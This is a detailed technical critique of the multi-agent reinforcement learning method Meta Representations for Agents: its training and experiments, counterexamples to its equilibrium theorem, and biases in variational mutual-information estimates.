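The product in brackets is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way, and negative when they conflict. The sequence of steps therefore raises the return on both batches and also moves the parameters towards values where a step that helps with one batch also helps with the other. In MRA the batches contain different graphs, so the steps favour values from which many focuses of attention would improve together. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent starting from such values should adapt quickly even if training never produced the graph it needs.

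The argument has some gaps. The two batches come from the same game, so the formula favours agreement between graphs within a game but gives no direct reason to expect agreement between games. The drift is also multiplied by an extra factor of $\beta$, which starts at 0.0003 in the experiments. The derivation assumes plain gradient steps, but the experiments used the Adam optimiser, which rescales them. If the detailed pseudocode is taken literally, it also reuses a single batch for all ten steps, which would leave little disagreement to resolve.

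Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha=1$, so the replacement rule in step 4 gives $\theta_{10}$. Only Reptile's update order remains, with ten updates on one game and then ten on the next, whereas joint training would average over games at every step. The 2022 paper does not report results for MRA with joint updates, so how much Reptile contributes is unknown.

Adaptation to a new game is a shorter version of training. The agents draw codes from $p(z\mid m')$, where $m'$ gives the new populations, then play, store the results and update the critic. The objective no longer includes the information terms, and $\theta$ and $\phi$ both follow the gradient of return, so the attention learns from reward for the first time. A Pac-Man in a game with unusually many ghosts can shift attention weight onto them because doing so increases its return. All the agents in the game adapt at the same time and may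 play many episodes, so this is much more demanding than SMERL's one trial per code and is not zero-shot coordination.

### Performance in the training games

Zhang and colleagues tested MRA in three simple two-dimensional worlds, running each model with four random seeds.

| World | How agents earn reward | Agents in the training games |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure collection | Touching treasures, which reappear elsewhere | 3, 6, 12, 24 |
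| Resource occupation | Occupying large resources with few others there | 6, 9, 12, 15 |
| Pac-Man-like world | Pac-Men eat food and avoid ghosts; ghosts touch Pac-Men | 4 Pac-Men and 2 ghosts; 6 and 3; 8 and 4 |

Meta Representations for Agents first tests whether training across several games helps in a single one. The tests used one game with 6 treasure collectors, one with 12 agents competing for 6 resources, and one with 8 Pac-Men and 4 ghosts. The baselines were agents with MRA's architecture that trained only in that game, a standard multi-agent algorithm called MADDPG with the same kind of attention, and Reptile with one policy for all the games. MRA outperformed all of them, although it had split its episodes among the training games and so had played only a quarter or a third as many episodes of the tested game as the single-game agents.

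The comparison with Reptile comes closest to testing the policy set, because Reptile also trained across games but had only one policy. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the information term from the effect of having six heads. Kumar and colleagues had run the equivalent control for SMERL, using several codes with no diversity bonus, and found that the codes alone produced some of the gain. The 2022 text has no such control for MRA.

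In the Pac-Man world, Zhang and colleagues also matched MRA agents with agents that had trained in a single game. They averaged the scores over agents in the same role and over 40 runs, and normalised them so that the highest is 1.

| Pac-Men | Ghosts | Pac-Man score | Ghost score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-game | Single-game | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Single-game | MRA | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| MRA | Single-game | 1.00 | 0.54 |
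| MRA | MRA | 0.85 | 0.89 |

MRA agents did better than single-game agents in both roles, against both kinds of opponent. Against MRA ghosts, for example, MRA Pac-Men scored 0.85 and single-game Pac-Men 0.59. These are the only results in which MRA agents faced opponents from a separate training run, and they still scored well. MRA Pac-Men scored more against the unfamiliar ghosts than against the ghosts they had trained with, presumably because the unfamiliar ones were weaker. MRA agents had trained on three games and single-game agents on only one, so the advantage could have come from broader training alone. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how much the scores varied between seeds.

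Zhang and colleagues next compared performance across all the training games, in treasure collection and in an eight-resource version of resource occupation, both with 3, 6, 12 and 24 agents. One baseline, EPC, trains agents in larger and larger groups and carries the best forward to the next size. Another, RL², uses a network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next, so it can infer what kind of game it is in. They report that EPC made poor use of what the games have in common because it had to refit its agents to each size, and that RL² did badly in some of the games.

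Meta Representations for Agents also tests a version of MRA that draws its codes uniformly, regardless of the game. In that version, some games dominated training at the expense of others. This is some evidence for letting the code depend on the group size, which $I(m;g\mid o)$ is meant to encourage. No run leaves out $I(g;a\mid o)$, the term that rewards distinguishable actions, so its contribution is unmeasured.

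### Larger groups and outnumbered Pac-Men

The adaptation tests used games that differed from those in training. One was a treasure game with 48 agents, twice the largest training group. Another was a treasure game without the extra guiding rewards that had made training easier. The last pitted 2 Pac-Men against 8 ghosts. Its total of ten agents was within the training range, but every Pac-Man game in training had two Pac-Men for each ghost, so this test gave the ghosts the advantage in numbers instead.

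MRA, EPC and RL² started from what they had learned in the training games, while MADDPG and a related algorithm, MAAC, started from scratch. Zhang and colleagues report that MRA adapted better than the others. In the game without guiding rewards, it needed fewer episodes and ended with better performance.

Earlier training can help most clearly when the Pac-Men are outnumbered. An untrained Pac-Man moving at random among eight ghosts dies almost at once, so it rarely discovers useful behaviour, and all the agents end up behaving almost randomly. MRA's Pac-Men already knew how to evade ghosts and could survive long enough to learn. But any competent starting policy would help, so the failure of MADDPG and MAAC is weak evidence for MRA's particular design. EPC and RL² are fairer comparisons because they also had prior training.

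In the zero-shot test, the agents played resource occupation with unseen numbers of agents and no further training. MRA outperformed EPC and RL². Its score was an average over codes, so the test measured how good a typical policy in the set was. Zhang and colleagues point out that trying every code and keeping the best would have raised the score. The argument for diversity depends on the best policy in the set, which could be excellent in an unfamiliar game even if the average was mediocre. Six trials would be enough to find it if all the agents used the same code, but six agents with separate codes have $6^6=46{,}656$ combinations to try.

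Apart from the Pac-Man scores in the table above, Zhang and colleagues published these comparisons only as plots. The plots show which method did better, but they make it hard to tell by how much, or to compare the gains in unseen and training games. Other plots suggest that training on three or four games works noticeably better than training on two.

### The same partners throughout

The experiments varied the size and make-up of the group far more than which agents were in it. An MRA agent's teammates always came from its own training run. Agents in the same role share parameters, so a teammate in that role was a copy of the agent, perhaps with a different code. In the adaptation tests, the copies kept learning together.

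A team like this could play well at every size and still depend on arbitrary conventions. Suppose all the collectors in a crowded treasure game learned to yield to whoever approached from the left. The habit would still work when the group grew from 24 agents to 48, because every added agent would share it. A collector from another training run might yield to whoever approached from the right, and no test of group size would reveal the problem. The Pac-Man comparison doesn't either, because all the unfamiliar agents in it were opponents.

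The standard cross-play test could settle whether MRA's agents can work with unfamiliar teammates. Researchers would only have to mix agents from different runs within a team and keep the group size fixed. Four seeds would give six pairs of runs. No one appears to have published such a test or an independent replication by late 2026. Recent research on changing teams has mostly moved on to problems such as games in which agents create new agents, and teams that have to cooperate with several groups of unfamiliar teammates at once.

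## Does the guarantee of equilibrium in unseen games hold?

Zhang and colleagues support Meta Representations for Agents with a theorem to the effect that an agent will hold an equilibrium strategy for every unseen game if it has enough codes and maximises the two information terms within a limit on NashConv. The theorem is false as stated. Several steps of the proof fail, and there are counterexamples in games with only two actions. A weaker claim about sets of policies that already cover the right behaviour still holds.

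This section discusses the proof in the January 2022 version. The proof Zhang and colleagues published in 2023 may differ in its details.

### The statement of the theorem

The theorem needs a measure of how much two policies differ. For policies $\pi$ and $\sigma$ of one agent, add up the differences in action probabilities in each state, then take the state where the total is largest:

$$\kappa(\pi,\sigma)=\max_s\sum_a|\pi(a\mid s)-\sigma(a\mid s)|$$

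"Always A" and "always B" differ by 2, the maximum. "Always A" and "A 95% of the time" differ by 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues assume that every game $m$ has a Lipschitz coefficient $\iota_m$ such that if one agent changes its policy by $\kappa$, the next-state probabilities change by at most $\iota_m\kappa$ in total. A coefficient of 1 works in every game, because moving 5% of the probability from one action to another can't move more than 5% of the probability between next states. The assumption is therefore mild, and its absence from the 2023 abstract matters little.

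Next comes a distance $\varsigma$ between the training games and the evaluation games. Take an equilibrium $\pi'$ of an evaluation game $m'$, remove agent $i$, and put in an agent $i'$ with the same role from an equilibrium $\pi$ of a training game $m$. The NashConv of the mixed group measures how badly the newcomer fits. The definition uses the best-fitting newcomer for each agent, then takes the worst result over all agents and evaluation games:

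$$\varsigma=\max_{m',\,i}\;\min_{m,\,i',\,\pi,\,\pi'}\text{NashConv}_{m'}(\pi^{i'},\pi'^{-i})$$

The $\varepsilon$-range strategy set $\hat\Pi$ contains every joint strategy whose NashConv is at most $\varepsilon$ in at least one training game. It is the target that the agents' own policy set should cover. Theorem 1 requires $\varepsilon$ to be large enough, and its condition simplifies to

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\varsigma\cdot\max_{m,\,m'}\frac{\gamma\iota_m+1-\gamma}{\gamma\iota_{m'}+1-\gamma}$$

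It also requires the agents to have at least as many policies as $\hat\Pi$ has members. Under these conditions, the theorem's conclusion concerns the parameters that solve

$$\max_{\phi,\psi}\;I(g;a\mid o)+I(m;g\mid o)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\pi\in\hat\Pi$$

For every evaluation game $m'$, the resulting policy set contains a joint strategy with $\text{NashConv}_{m'}=0$.

The proof uses three lemmas. Lemma 1 relates differences between policies to differences in return. Lemma 2 uses that relation to place the evaluation equilibria inside $\hat\Pi$. Lemma 3 introduces a log-likelihood objective that supposedly makes the agents' set cover $\hat\Pi$, and a last step turns that objective into mutual information.

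### Similar policies earn similar returns

Lemma 1 limits what an agent loses by playing something close to its best response. If its policy differs from the best response by $\kappa$, the loss is at most

$$\left(\frac{\gamma\,\iota_m}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)\kappa$$

NashConv is at most the sum of these limits over the agents. The $1/(1-\gamma)$ part covers reward the agent loses by acting differently in the same states. The other part covers reward it loses by reaching different states as a result. If one step shifts the next-state probabilities by $\delta$, then $t$ steps shift them by at most $t\delta$. Summing $t\gamma^t$ over all steps gives $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$.

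The lemma is correct but loose. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a Lipschitz coefficient of 1, the constant in front of $\kappa$ is $90+10=100$. Rewards in these games lie between 0 and 1, so returns lie between 0 and 10, and no agent can lose more than 10. The bound reaches 10 at $\kappa=0.1$, when the agent gives a wrong action 5% of the probability, so it rules out no possible loss at larger values of $\kappa$.

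Consider the harshest possible game for a careless agent. It earns 1 at every step until its first mistake, and 0 from then on. A perfect policy earns 10. A policy that errs 5% of the time at each step earns

$$\sum_t 0.9^t\times0.95^{\,t+1}=\frac{0.95}{1-0.855}\approx6.55$$

The loss is about 3.45, the largest possible in any game with the same discount and $\kappa$, because the two policies act identically until the first mistake. Lemma 1 allows a loss of 10.

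Much of the slack comes from letting the shift grow as $t\delta$ without limit, although two probability distributions can't differ by more than 2. The simulation lemma, a standard result on how errors in an environment model affect estimated returns, has a similar weakness. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the original bound becomes vacuous at the large discount factors common in reinforcement learning, and gives the tightest possible version.

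The bound in Lemma 1 is also at least twice the true loss in every game. The sum in $\kappa$ counts each piece of shifted probability twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, but with rewards between 0 and 1 the agent can lose reward from it only once. This would matter little for an upper bound, but Lemma 2 does not use the bound as an upper bound.

### A small loss can hide a large difference

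Lemma 2 has to show that a policy from an evaluation equilibrium would do well enough in some training game to belong to $\hat\Pi$. The distance $\varsigma$ concerns the reverse substitution, a training policy in an evaluation game. Zhang and colleagues connect the two substitutions using $\kappa$, the difference between the two policies.

That requires inferring a small difference from a small loss, whereas Lemma 1 only supports the reverse. To make the inference, the appendix treats the upper bound as an equality. It sets $\varsigma$ equal to $\kappa$ times the constant for the evaluation game, solves for $\kappa$, and multiplies by the constant for the training game, which produces the ratio of constants in the theorem's condition. But the bound is always at least double the true loss, so the equality fails whenever $\varsigma$ is above zero. Even without the factor of two, the equality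 would hold only if the bound were tight for the particular policies being compared.

A one-round example shows that this matters. Each agent picks A or B, and its reward depends on its own choice and the number of agents playing.

| Game | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| Training, two agents | 1 | 0 |
| Evaluation, three agents | 0.9 | 1 |

Everyone plays A in the only training equilibrium and B in the only evaluation equilibrium. One A-player placed in the evaluation game loses 0.1, so $\varsigma=0.1$. The game has a single round, so $\gamma=0$ and the condition becomes $\varepsilon\ge0.1$. We take $\varepsilon=0.1$.

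In the training game, however, an agent that plays B loses 1, so no joint strategy in $\hat\Pi$ has an agent that plays B more than 10% of the time. This excludes "always B" however many codes the agents have, and an agent that plays B as often as the constraint allows still falls 0.09 short in the evaluation game. Lemma 2 and Theorem 1 are therefore both false in this example. If both games have the same Lipschitz coefficient, repeating the round with a discount factor of 0.9 would multiply every loss by ten and would not help.

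The old habit loses little in the new game, and $\varsigma$ measures only that loss. It does not measure how the new habit would have done in the old game, where it would have been disastrous. Similarly, a Pac-Man that learned caution among many ghosts could miss a little food in a quiet game, but the boldness that suits the quiet game would have killed it in training.

The threshold also depends on the Lipschitz coefficients in a strange way. These are its values with a discount factor of 0.9:

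| Training coefficient | Evaluation coefficient | Smallest $\varepsilon$ allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $\varsigma$ |
| 0.5 | 1 | $0.55\,\varsigma$ |
| 1 | 0.5 | $1.82\,\varsigma$ |
| 1 | 0.1 | $5.26\,\varsigma$ |

The more influence agents have in the evaluation game, the smaller the target set may be. This would make sense if the Lipschitz bound were tight, since a small difference between policies would then account for the whole loss. But the assumption only requires a coefficient large enough for the bound to hold, so if 1 works, 1,000 does too. Choosing 1,000 for the evaluation game would cut the threshold to about $0.001\,\varsigma$ without changing either game. Requiring the smallest coefficient that works would prevent this, but the two-action game above would still be a counterexample.

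The same lemma has two more problems. The first is that, after substituting a policy into a training equilibrium, Zhang and colleagues count only what the substituted agent could gain by changing back, but the other agents may also gain by changing. If one player in the A/B game switches from AA to B, NashConv is 2, as for any mismatched pair, but their calculation gives 1. The undercount could be worse in larger groups.

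The other problem is that the lemma is about joint strategies, but its proof is about single agents. An equilibrium for 48 agents can't be a member of a set of joint strategies for 24 or fewer. The proof is meant to show that each agent's part of the equilibrium appears somewhere in $\hat\Pi$. Since MRA's agents draw their codes separately, they could in principle assemble the parts. But the definition of $\varsigma$ lets each agent use a different equilibrium $\pi'$, so one player's part might come from AA and the other's from BB, which together don't make an equilibrium.

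### A coin toss passes the coverage test

Suppose $\hat\Pi$ did contain everything the agents need. They would still have to learn it. Lemma 3 uses the following objective for their policy set $\Pi$:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\min_{\hat\pi\in\hat\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi}\big[\log_2\pi(a\mid o)\big]$$

The score is the average log-probability that $\pi$ assigns to actions generated by a target strategy $\hat\pi$, and the objective is the worst score across all targets. According to the lemma, a large enough set that maximises this objective must contain a copy of every target.

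The appendix gives the optimal value as 1, which is impossible because the logarithm of a probability is never above 0. That could be a slip. The larger problem is that one very random policy can reach the optimum on its own.

Consider a case with one player, two actions, and three targets: always A, always B, and a fair coin flip between them. We can compare a policy set that contains only the coin flip with one that contains all three, scoring each target against the policy in the set that predicts it best.

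| Target | Coin only | All three policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | −1 | 0 |
| Always B | −1 | 0 |
| Fair coin | −1 | −1 |
| Worst score | −1 | −1 |

No score in the last row can exceed −1, because even a perfect copy of a coin-tosser can't predict the coin. The set with one policy is therefore optimal, even though it doesn't contain "always A" or "always B". Zhang and colleagues write the maximum and minimum in two different orders and treat them as equivalent, but this set is optimal under both. With more actions, a policy that picks uniformly among them has the same effect whenever the target set includes it.

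The target set $\hat\Pi$ will often include random play by both players. In the A/B game, both players tossing coins is an equilibrium, so this joint strategy belongs to $\hat\Pi$ for every value of $\varepsilon$. In other games, a large enough $\varepsilon$ would include random play.

A natural repair to Lemma 3 is to use the KL divergence $D(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi)$ as the score, which allows for some targets being unpredictable. The worst divergence is 1 bit for the coin alone and 0 for the full set, so minimising it does push the agents towards covering every target. However, the repaired objective lacks the entropy term that the rest of the proof depends on, and every set that covers the targets scores 0, whatever its information.

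### From entropy to information

When a policy copies its target exactly, the log-likelihood equals $-H(\hat\pi)$, the negative of the target's entropy. Zhang and colleagues use this to replace the coverage objective with the maximum entropy of a policy in $\hat\Pi$. The highest-entropy target is the hardest to predict, but finding it is a different task from covering every policy in $\hat\Pi$, and the table above shows how much the results can differ.

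They then split the entropy into information terms. The correct split, from the definition of mutual information, is

$$H(a\mid o)=I(g;a\mid o)+H(a\mid o,g)$$

Zhang and colleagues go from maximising $H(a\mid o)$ to maximising $I(g;a\mid o)$. This step requires $H(a\mid o,g)$ to be zero, which is true only if $g$ and $o$ determine the action. They drop the term because the policy set is large, but the size of the set doesn't affect whether the term is zero. For example, if an agent has a million codes and chooses between two actions by a fair coin toss under every code, $H(a\mid o)$ is 1 bit and $I(g;a\mid o)$ is zero.

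Their own version of the split has an extra term for the game, and this leads to double counting. Once $o$ and $g$ are known, the game $m$ has no further effect on the agent's choice of action. The chain rule then gives

$$I(m;a\mid o)+I(g;a\mid m,o)=I(g;a\mid o)$$

The appendix starts from the left side, which is correct, and then replaces $I(g;a\mid m,o)$ with $I(g;a\mid o)$. This double-counts what the action reveals about the game. Suppose two equally common games look the same to the agent, and a code gives it a representation that identifies the game. The agent plays A in one and B in the other. The action has only 1 bit of entropy, but the appendix's sum is 2 bits.

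Finally, the proof replaces $I(m;a\mid o)$ with $I(m;g\mid o)$. The representation may record facts about the game that the policy ignores, so $I(m;g\mid o)$ can be large while $I(m;a\mid o)$ is zero. $I(m;g\mid o)$ is an upper bound on $I(m;a\mid o)$, but raising an upper bound doesn't necessarily raise the quantity it bounds. A correct derivation would leave $I(g;a\mid o)$ alone. The game term may still help in practice, as the weaker results with uniformly drawn codes suggest, but this proof doesn't explain why.

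These errors matter even when $\varepsilon$ is so large that $\hat\Pi$ contains everything. Suppose training and evaluation both use the version of the A/B game in which one player scores on a match and the other on a mismatch. Then $\varsigma=0$ and the theorem permits any $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=1$, every joint strategy is in $\hat\Pi$. The information term reaches its maximum of 1 bit only if each code that an agent ever draws fixes its action, so an optimal set consists of "always A" and "always B". No pair of those policies is an equilibrium, since one player always gains by switching. In the only equilibrium, both players choose A or B with equal probability, and maximising information excludes that policy from the set.

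An agent that drew a new code for each round would look to its opponent as if it were tossing a coin. MRA's agents keep one code for a whole episode, which would give an observant opponent time to exploit it. In either case, the theorem is about the policies in the set, none of which is the equilibrium policy.

Problems can arise even without randomness. Suppose a lamp shows red or blue, and the right action is A on red and B on blue. A set with "always A" and "always B" has 1 bit of information under each colour, which is the maximum, but it doesn't contain the right policy. The information term compares actions one observation at a time, so it can reach its maximum while most combinations of actions across observations are missing. Adding more codes would make room for the missing combinations but wouldn't create an incentive to learn them.

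### What can be saved

Despite the errors in its proof, the conclusion of Theorem 1 is true in some games. One example is one-round games in which every agent always has the same actions and $\varepsilon$ is large enough to admit every strategy. If there are at least as many codes as actions, maximum information requires every action to appear in the set with certainty under some code. Agents who draw codes separately can then form any combination of fixed actions, including every equilibrium that needs no randomness. The guarantee is real but rather empty, since the set contains an equilibrium simply because it contains every fixed action.

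In longer games, a more useful claim is that if the agents' set contains a joint strategy whose action probabilities are close enough to those of an equilibrium, that joint strategy has a low NashConv. Suppose both players in the A/B game choose A 95% of the time. They match with probability $0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$, and either could raise this to 0.95 by always choosing A, so NashConv is 0.09. Arguments like Lemma 1 extend this to many steps, but the constants become very large as the discount factor approaches 1.

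A repaired Lemma 2 could start from the same place, but limit the difference $\kappa$ between training and evaluation policies directly instead of defining $\varsigma$ by the loss in the evaluation game. A bound that counted every agent's possible gain would then give a safe value of $\varepsilon$. In the two-action counterexample, $\kappa$ is 2, its maximum, so this version would correctly treat the games as far apart. Using it would also require knowing $\kappa$ for games the agents have never played, and a training objective other than $I(g;a\mid o)$ to make the agents cover the target.

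Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The Lipschitz coefficients are unknown, $\varsigma$ is hard to compute, and the theorem requires an extremely large code space, which they describe as impractical. If nothing restricts the evaluation games, the number of strategies the set needs has no upper limit. They also concede that MRA's alternating updates won't always find the optimal set, and suggest restricting the evaluation games or using continuous codes. These limits on applying the theorem would remain even if it were true. MRA's experimental results don't depend on the proof.

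Other work on learning across games has more modest guarantees. *Meta Learning in Games* gives convergence rates that depend on how similar the games in a sequence are, which for two-player zero-sum games means how much the equilibria vary from game to game. *Multi-Agent Meta-Reinforcement Learning* extends this kind of result to Markov games, including two-player zero-sum games and potential games, in which a single function tracks every agent's incentive to change its policy. For general games, its results concern coarse correlated equilibria, a weaker solution than Nash. In both papers, agents learn faster in a new game because of earlier ones, but they still have to learn. This is closer to MRA's adaptation than to the zero-shot claim in Theorem 1.

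For large populations, approximation can also provide a guarantee. In *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, Cont and Hu (2025) consider players who fall into groups of nearly identical members, much like MRA's roles. They prove that the equilibria of a simpler auxiliary game yield approximate equilibria of the original, and they quantify the error. Constructing the auxiliary game requires knowing the original well, which is hard for an unseen game, but the result doesn't depend on a diverse policy set happening to contain an equilibrium.

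### An equilibrium with whom?

Even a full proof of Theorem 1 would not guarantee that agents from different policy sets coordinate. In the A/B game, a set whose only joint strategy is AA would satisfy the theorem's conclusion, and so would a set whose only joint strategy is BB. But an agent from one set paired with an agent from the other would score 0.

The theorem gives a joint strategy for all the players in the game, so it assumes that one training run controls them all. An unseen partner or opponent has its own policy, and the agent's equilibrium strategy is guaranteed to be a good reply only to the other players' strategies in that equilibrium.

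A larger set helps only if the agents can choose from it together, and MRA's agents draw their codes separately. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) uses correlated equilibria, which can solve this problem within one training run. In a correlated equilibrium, players receive recommendations from a common source, and none gains by disobeying. For example, if both players choose A when a public coin lands heads and B when it lands tails, they always match. Agents who have never met lack such a shared signal unless someone arranges it beforehand.

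An equilibrium can also give a poor result, as when both players toss coins in the A/B game. Zhang and colleagues recognise that a Nash equilibrium may fall short of the best joint outcome, and suggest measures of total welfare as a topic for later work.

In two-player zero-sum games, a sound version of the theorem would be worth far more. Equilibria there are interchangeable, and each player's half of one also secures the value of the game, the most that the player can guarantee, against every possible opponent. Coin-tossing in the match/mismatch game has this property. (The two scores in that game always add up to 1, which for strategic purposes is the same as zero-sum.)

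The guarantee also weakens only gradually as players move away from equilibrium. If a joint strategy in a two-player zero-sum game has a NashConv of 0.1, either player can use its part of that strategy against a stranger and expect to score at most 0.1 below the value of the game. In the A/B game, by contrast, a player whose joint strategy has a NashConv of zero can still get the worst possible score with a stranger.

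Learning against unfamiliar opponents follows a similar pattern. In *Online Learning In Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2020) gave an algorithm for an agent that can't see its opponents' actions. Its total shortfall from the minimax value, the return that the agent could guarantee against the worst opponent, grows roughly as $K^{2/3}$ over $K$ episodes. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, and the bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponents have. Guaranteeing this return is much easier than doing as well as the best response to the opponents the agent actually faced, which is statistically hard.

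MRA's games don't have the zero-sum advantage. MRA is mainly meant to handle changes in the number of agents, and interchangeability generally disappears with a third player. If we add a player to the A/B game who has no choices and pays the other two 1 each whenever they match, the total is always zero, but AA and BB are still rival conventions and a mixed pair still earns nothing. The Pac-Man world has many players and isn't zero-sum either, since Pac-Men gain from food without the ghosts losing anything. The safety property could hold again if one controller ran all the Pac-Men, another ran all the ghosts, and the food were removed. It would then protect one whole team against the other, but not a single Pac-Man among unfamiliar teammates.

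## When does the computed bound match the true mutual information?

Theorem 1 applies to agents that maximise mutual information. In practice, agents maximise an estimate computed from samples and learned networks, which can be far too low or far too high. The direction of the error depends on which unknown distribution the estimate approximates.

### Replacing an unknown distribution

Written as an average log-ratio, mutual information is

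$$I(X;Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p(x)}\right]$$

The distribution $p(x\mid y)$ is often unknown. A variational bound replaces it with a learned distribution $q(x\mid y)$, such as the output of a classifier that predicts $x$ from $y$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ splits the information into two parts:

$$I(X;Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{q(x\mid y)}{p(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_y\Big[D\big(p(x\mid y)\,\|\,q(x\mid y)\big)\Big]$$

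A KL divergence is never negative, so the first part is a lower bound on the true information. The gap between them is the average KL divergence between the true conditional distribution and the learned one, so it is zero only if the two distributions agree for every $y$ that occurs.

The true information is 0.53 bits for the noisy A/B agent, whose codes are 90% reliable. Suppose four classifiers predict the agent's code from its action. They all favour the same code and differ only in how much probability they give it.

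| Probability given to the likelier code | Lower bound (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 (correct) | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 0.999 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

All four classifiers are right equally often, so accuracy alone doesn't make the bound tight. With still more confidence, the bound becomes negative.

Replacing the other distribution gives an upper bound. Suppose $p(y\mid x)$ is known but the overall distribution $p(y)$ isn't. With a learned $q(y)$ in its place,

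$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y)}\right]=I(X;Y)+D\big(p(y)\,\|\,q(y)\big)$$

This value is never below the true mutual information, and equals it when $q(y)=p(y)$. In *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) trace both bounds to Barber and Agakov (2003) and compare them with later ones.

### Averaging over the codes

For $I(g;a\mid o)$, the agent's own policy supplies the conditional distribution $\pi(a\mid o,g)$, so it doesn't have to be estimated. Zhang and colleagues, however, compute the ratio with the slow-moving copy of the policy. Because the copy appears in both the numerator and the denominator, the result is still a lower bound if the average over codes is exact. The copy's error in the numerator lowers the value by at least as much as its error in the denominator raises it.

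The difficult term to compute is the average $p(a\mid o)$, which MRA estimates from $n$ fresh codes. The estimate is right on average, but its logarithm is too low on average, because an underestimate lowers the logarithm by more than an equal overestimate raises it. The information formula subtracts this logarithm, so the computed information is too high on average.

Poole and colleagues show that counting the original code among the samples reverses the bias. If the average covers $K$ codes including the original, it can't be smaller than $\pi(a\mid o,g)/K$. The ratio is then at most $K$, and the computed information at most $\log_2 K$. Both versions are easy to work out for the noisy A/B agent, whose true value is 0.53 bits:

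| Fresh codes | Fresh codes only | Original code included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

With one fresh code, the first version gives more than 1 bit, which is impossible for an agent with two actions. If the codes were noiseless, its average would be infinite, because sometimes none of the fresh codes could produce the action.

The lower version can't exceed $\log_2 K$, and it stays below the true value for every finite $K$ unless the information is zero. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, analyse the second limitation for InfoNCE, a widely used estimator of the same form. They conclude that InfoNCE shouldn't count as a direct estimate of mutual information. However, the exact maximum they state is too low. For 2 bits of true mutual information and $K=4$, they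 give 1.19 bits, but an agent with four equally likely noiseless codes reaches 1.32.

MRA could avoid the whole problem. It has only six codes and knows the probability of each, so it could run the policy once per code and compute

$$p(a\mid o)=\sum_{z=1}^{6}p(z\mid m)\,\pi\big(a\mid o,\phi(o,z)\big)$$

This has no sampling bias in either direction. Sampling makes sense only when the codes are continuous or too numerous to list.

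### Reading the game off the observation

For $I(m;g\mid o)$, MRA's game classifier $q(m\mid o,g)$ gives the lower bound

$$I(m;g\mid o)\;\ge\;H(m\mid o)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(m\mid o,g)\big]$$

Zhang and colleagues replace $H(m\mid o)$, the uncertainty about the game given the observation, with $\log_2|\mathcal{M}|$, where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of training games. Suppose there are four equally likely games, the observation gives no hint which one it is, and the classifier always gives probability 0.7 to the right one. The bound is then $2+\log_2 0.7\approx1.49$ bits. The true information is 2 bits, because the classifier always ranks the right game first, so its input is enough to identify the game. The bound is 0.51 bits too low only because the classifier is underconfident.

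If a classifier assigns probability 0.7 to its top prediction and 0.1 to each of the three alternatives, and these probabilities are accurate, it is right 70% of the time and the bound is only 0.64 bits.

The replacement is valid only if the games are equally likely and the observation reveals nothing about them. In MRA, the observation reveals the group size, which is different in every training game of a set. The observation therefore identifies the game, so $H(m\mid o)=0$ and $I(m;g\mid o)=0$ whatever the graph contains. Zhang and colleagues' formula would still give 1.49 bits for the classifier above, and 2 bits for one that counted perfectly.

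The formula is really a lower bound on a different quantity, the information that the observation and the graph together carry about the game:

$$\log_2|\mathcal{M}|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(m\mid o,g)\big]\;\le\; I(m;o,g)=I(m;o)+I(m;g\mid o)$$

In these games, $I(m;o)$ accounts for all of it. The same prediction loss also adjusts the code probabilities $p(z\mid m)$ during training. Once the classifier can count entries, its loss is near zero whichever codes the games use, so the loss does little to push the codes apart. The push may have been stronger before the classifier learned to count, which could explain why learned code probabilities still did better than uniform ones in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. They also plot the classifier's loss during training, but a low loss wouldn't show that the graph had become informative.

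One possible fix is to train a second classifier on the observation alone and subtract its score. The difference would approximate $I(m;g\mid o)$, but it would no longer be a bound, because the first classifier's error lowers it and the second's raises it. If the aim is only for different games to use different codes, $I(m;z)$ is a better target. With four games and six codes, it can be computed without a classifier from 24 known probabilities and the frequency of each game.

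### How much information can a sample certify?

A variational bound holds on average over all possible data, but an estimate from a finite sample can exceed the true mutual information by chance. A classifier that has memorised its training examples will also score too well on them. Ideally, a method would take $N$ samples and return a value that is almost certainly below the true mutual information, whatever the distributions are.

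*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proved that no such method can return much more than the logarithm of the sample size. In the simplest version, the method is given the exact joint distribution $p$ of the two variables and $N$ samples from $q$, the distribution they would have if they were independent. Its answer still can't reliably exceed $\ln N$ nats. Certifying 20 nats (about 29 bits) would therefore take $e^{20}$ samples, or nearly 500 million.

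The proof replaces $q$ with a mixture that draws from $p$ with probability $1/N$ and from $q$ otherwise. At least a quarter of the time, $N$ samples from the mixture contain no draw from $p$, so the method can't distinguish them from samples from $q$. But the KL divergence between $p$ and the mixture is at most $\ln N$, because the mixture gives every outcome at least $1/N$ of its probability under $p$. A method that almost never overestimates the divergence for the mixture must therefore keep its estimates below $\ln N$ for $q$ as well.

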